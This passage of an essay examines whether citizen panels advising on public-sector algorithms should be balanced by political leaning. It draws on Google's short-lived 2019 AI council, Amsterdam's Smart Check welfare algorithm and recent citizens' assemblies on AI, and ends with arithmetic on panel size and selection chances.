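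Choosing people by group has drawbacks. Mansbridge considers the greatest to be *essentialism*, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential identity. If a panel has one Black member, people may treat that person's opinion as the Black opinion, and the same could happen to a lone conservative. *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (Mansbridge, 2015) adds that attention to people's backgrounds can distract from their ability and willingness to promote good policies. Mansbridge (2023) suggests that the effort people put into this kind of representation should vary with the need for it.

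### Party lines and the limits of opinion

Reserving seats for liberals and conservatives could make party conflict worse. Someone in the conservative seat may feel obliged to defend a conservative position, even on a subject like juvenile records in risk scores, on which the parties have not yet taken positions. Mansbridge discusses a similar risk, that institutions which encourage people to see themselves as members of a subgroup will weaken their ties to everyone else. She adds that such institutions can draw people into public life, and that scholars in 1999 knew little about when each effect would occur.

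Organisers can reduce this risk by privately asking volunteers to place themselves on a left–right scale and using the answers to select the panel, without labelling any seat by political leaning. Even a balanced panel may not reach agreement, though. The hour of discussion in Pierson's class narrowed the gender gap on one question and widened it on another. A divided panel can still be useful if it tells the county what its members disagree about and why.

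A panel's opinion, like a survey's result, cannot settle what is fair. This is equally true of panels that balance only race and gender, and of panels of experts. A politically mixed panel at least has a better chance of hearing the arguments against its own conclusion. For the same reason that a panel cannot settle what is fair, political balance is no reason to choose a midpoint between two sides, and constitutional rights shouldn't depend on who happens to be on a panel.

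It also raises the question of whether some views should be excluded. Mansbridge thinks a representative body should to some degree select against views that are useless or harmful to society. But people on the left and right will disagree about which views those are, and in 2019 a disagreement of this kind ended an advisory council at Google.

### Google's council of eight

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that they would provide "diverse perspectives" but did not explain how Google had chosen them. Most were academics. The others included a former diplomat, the head of a company working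 on drones and automation, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees responded with an open letter calling for the removal of James, whose views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". By 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had already withdrawn from the council. Google dissolved it on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying that it could not work as intended in "the current environment".

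The letter's signatories wanted "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making" because those communities are most exposed to harm. One of the employees who drafted the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI fails for exactly the people whom Heritage's policies would hurt, and that James was more than just a conservative voice. On this view, Google's mistake was to include someone who opposed those people's interests. MIT Technology Review also suggested that Google may have chosen James to appease its critics on the right, which would mean the company treated political diversity as a matter of public relations.

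James is a Black woman, so judged by race and gender alone, she would have added to the council's diversity. Mansbridge describes a similar case, in which several African American organisations opposed Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court because of his views. Many people clearly care about the politics of those who sit on such bodies, whether or not the organisers ask about it.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether political balance can work. Google picked a prominent leader with a long public record, gave no reason for the choice, and left her looking like the only representative of the American right. The protesters objected to her record, and they might have reacted differently to an ordinary conservative chosen at random, who would have given them less to object to.

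### Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check, an algorithm for deciding which benefit applications needed investigation. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the program and describe it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The version the city tested on real applications used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. City officials defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations equally across groups.

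The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, did not. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), the ordinance that established the council, allowed it up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for people in the welfare system, and the rest were for organisations that represented them. The city appointed members the council had nominated, and aimed for a council that mirrored the people it served. The ordinance had no rule about members' politics.

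Officials presented their plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and they worried that the city was using algorithms without democratic control. They also argued that analysing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead.

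In its first tests, in May 2022, the algorithm was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by changing the weight of cases in the training data. When they tried the program on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The two accounts differ on the other results. The reporters found that the program flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. According to both, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023.

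The council had identified a real danger more than a year before the trial, which supports the argument for consulting people with direct experience. Its members may also have been close to unanimous from the start. One of them, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that "everyone was against it". Nobody recorded the members' politics, but a body of welfare recipients and their advocates was unlikely to include anyone whose main concern was fraud, which made the council easier to dismiss. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

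A politically mixed panel might have been harder to ignore, but it might also have split and given the city a weaker warning. Perhaps it is better to let the people affected speak for themselves and leave the balancing to elected politicians. According to the Pulitzer Center, though, Amsterdam's city council members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, felt that officials were informing the council rather than consulting it. She believes that questions such as what counts as bias are where "politics comes in, or ethics".

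The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the decision to do so, cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, but gives no further details. A new advisory council has replaced it. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), an amendment to the new council's rules, it has up to twelve members, and at least six should be welfare clients or represent them. The city also wants a mix of backgrounds, districts and types of client, but again has no political criterion.

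### Drawing a panel by lot

Instead of appointing people, organisers can use *stratified random selection*. They invite a large random sample of the population and ask interested people for details such as their age, gender and education. They then draw the panel at random from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the panel resembles the population. For example, the University of Zurich reports that 2,004 people registered for the Swiss Citizens' Assembly of 2025, most of them men, and that a second draw corrected the imbalance.

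EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a panel selected partly for political balance. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for four days of meetings. From the volunteers, the organisers selected 40 people, aiming to balance region, sex, age, education and political position. The table shows where people at each stage placed themselves on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), excluding those who did not answer.

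| Group | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire respondents (663) | 25.8% | 63.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteers (161) | 27.3% | 65.8% | 6.8% |
| Final panel (37) | 29.7% | 62.2% | 8.1% |

(The left-hand group covers four points on the scale and the right-hand group only three, so a larger share on the left does not in itself mean that the region leans left.)

People on the right were less willing to take part. About 74 respondents placed themselves between 8 and 10, and 11 of them (15%) volunteered, compared with 25% of the others. The draw corrected for only part of this difference. The final panel had three people from the right, and a fourth would have brought their share very close to that among respondents. The draw could not correct for the nine in ten people who never answered the questionnaire, whose politics are unknown.

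The Swiss panel was balanced by political leaning, though imperfectly. It discussed AI in general, and none of its 20 proposals addressed whether a particular feature or program was acceptable. But its members did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and they asked for limits on how far AI systems can decide on their own.

Two panels from 2026 seem to have been selected without regard to political leaning. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 29 residents spent about 40 hours on recommendations for the county's use of AI, and proposed that AI should never be solely responsible for decisions about people's rights or benefits. The organisers had sent out 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more to social services to reach people without a permanent address. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article from Mehr Demokratie, a German association that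 promotes citizen participation, mentions age, gender, background and place of residence as selection criteria, but not politics. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, 80 residents discussed AI in care for older people. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, that panel matched the population by age, gender, origin, size of community and education.

The omission of politics is more surprising in the American case, because politics predicts opinions about algorithmic fairness much better in the United States than it seems to in Europe. However, the article gives the criteria only as examples, so the organisers may have considered politics too.

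### What adding politics costs

Adding political leaning to the draw need not require more seats. A panel of 12 can have six women and six men, and also be split into four liberals, four moderates and four conservatives. But if only these totals are fixed, all four conservatives could be white men, and the panel would not hear from conservative women or Black conservatives.

Representing every combination of gender, race and political leaning takes a much larger panel than covering gender and race alone. Two genders and four racial groups make 8 combinations. Adding three political groups raises this to 24, and using the bail survey's five-point political scale instead raises it to 40. With two people for each combination, the panel grows from 16 to 48 or 80. It also wouldn't resemble the population, because rare combinations would have as many seats as common ones. In a proportional panel,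 a group that makes up 2% of the population gets one seat in every 50, so a small panel can't be proportional and still include every combination.

Organisers also need enough volunteers. In a draw of this kind, each person's chance of selection is

chance = (seats for the group) / (volunteers in the group)

To match the questionnaire respondents, the Swiss panel needed about 4.5 of its 40 seats for people between 8 and 10 on the scale. With 11 such volunteers, each would have had a 41% chance of a seat, compared with about 24% for everyone else. This is quite manageable. But if the organisers had wanted a third of the panel to come from that group, 11 volunteers would not have filled the 13 seats, and they would have had to send more letters. In many American states the voter register lists people's party, so organisers there could send extra invitations to whichever side volunteers less.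 (Washington is not one of those states.)

Political leaning is also harder to verify than age or address. About a tenth of the Swiss respondents left the question about it blank, and anyone who guessed that the organisers needed more conservatives could have falsely claimed to be one.

For a very small panel, these costs may buy little. Judging by the standard errors in the bail survey, people with the same politics and background still differ in their ratings of juvenile misdemeanours, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Two panels of *n* people with an identical political mix would therefore differ by chance, on average, by about

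0.8 × √2 × 1.8 / √*n*

or 0.6 points for panels of 12. The liberal and even panels in the cut-off example were only 0.37 points apart. The luck of the draw matters less than that difference in politics only once a panel has more than about 30 members. This calculation treats a panel as a small opinion poll, which is not its main purpose, since its members can learn from experts and explain their reasons. A county that mainly wants to know how liberals and conservatives rate a feature would do better to run a survey. To estimate each group's average rating to within a quarter of a point, it would need about 200 people from each.
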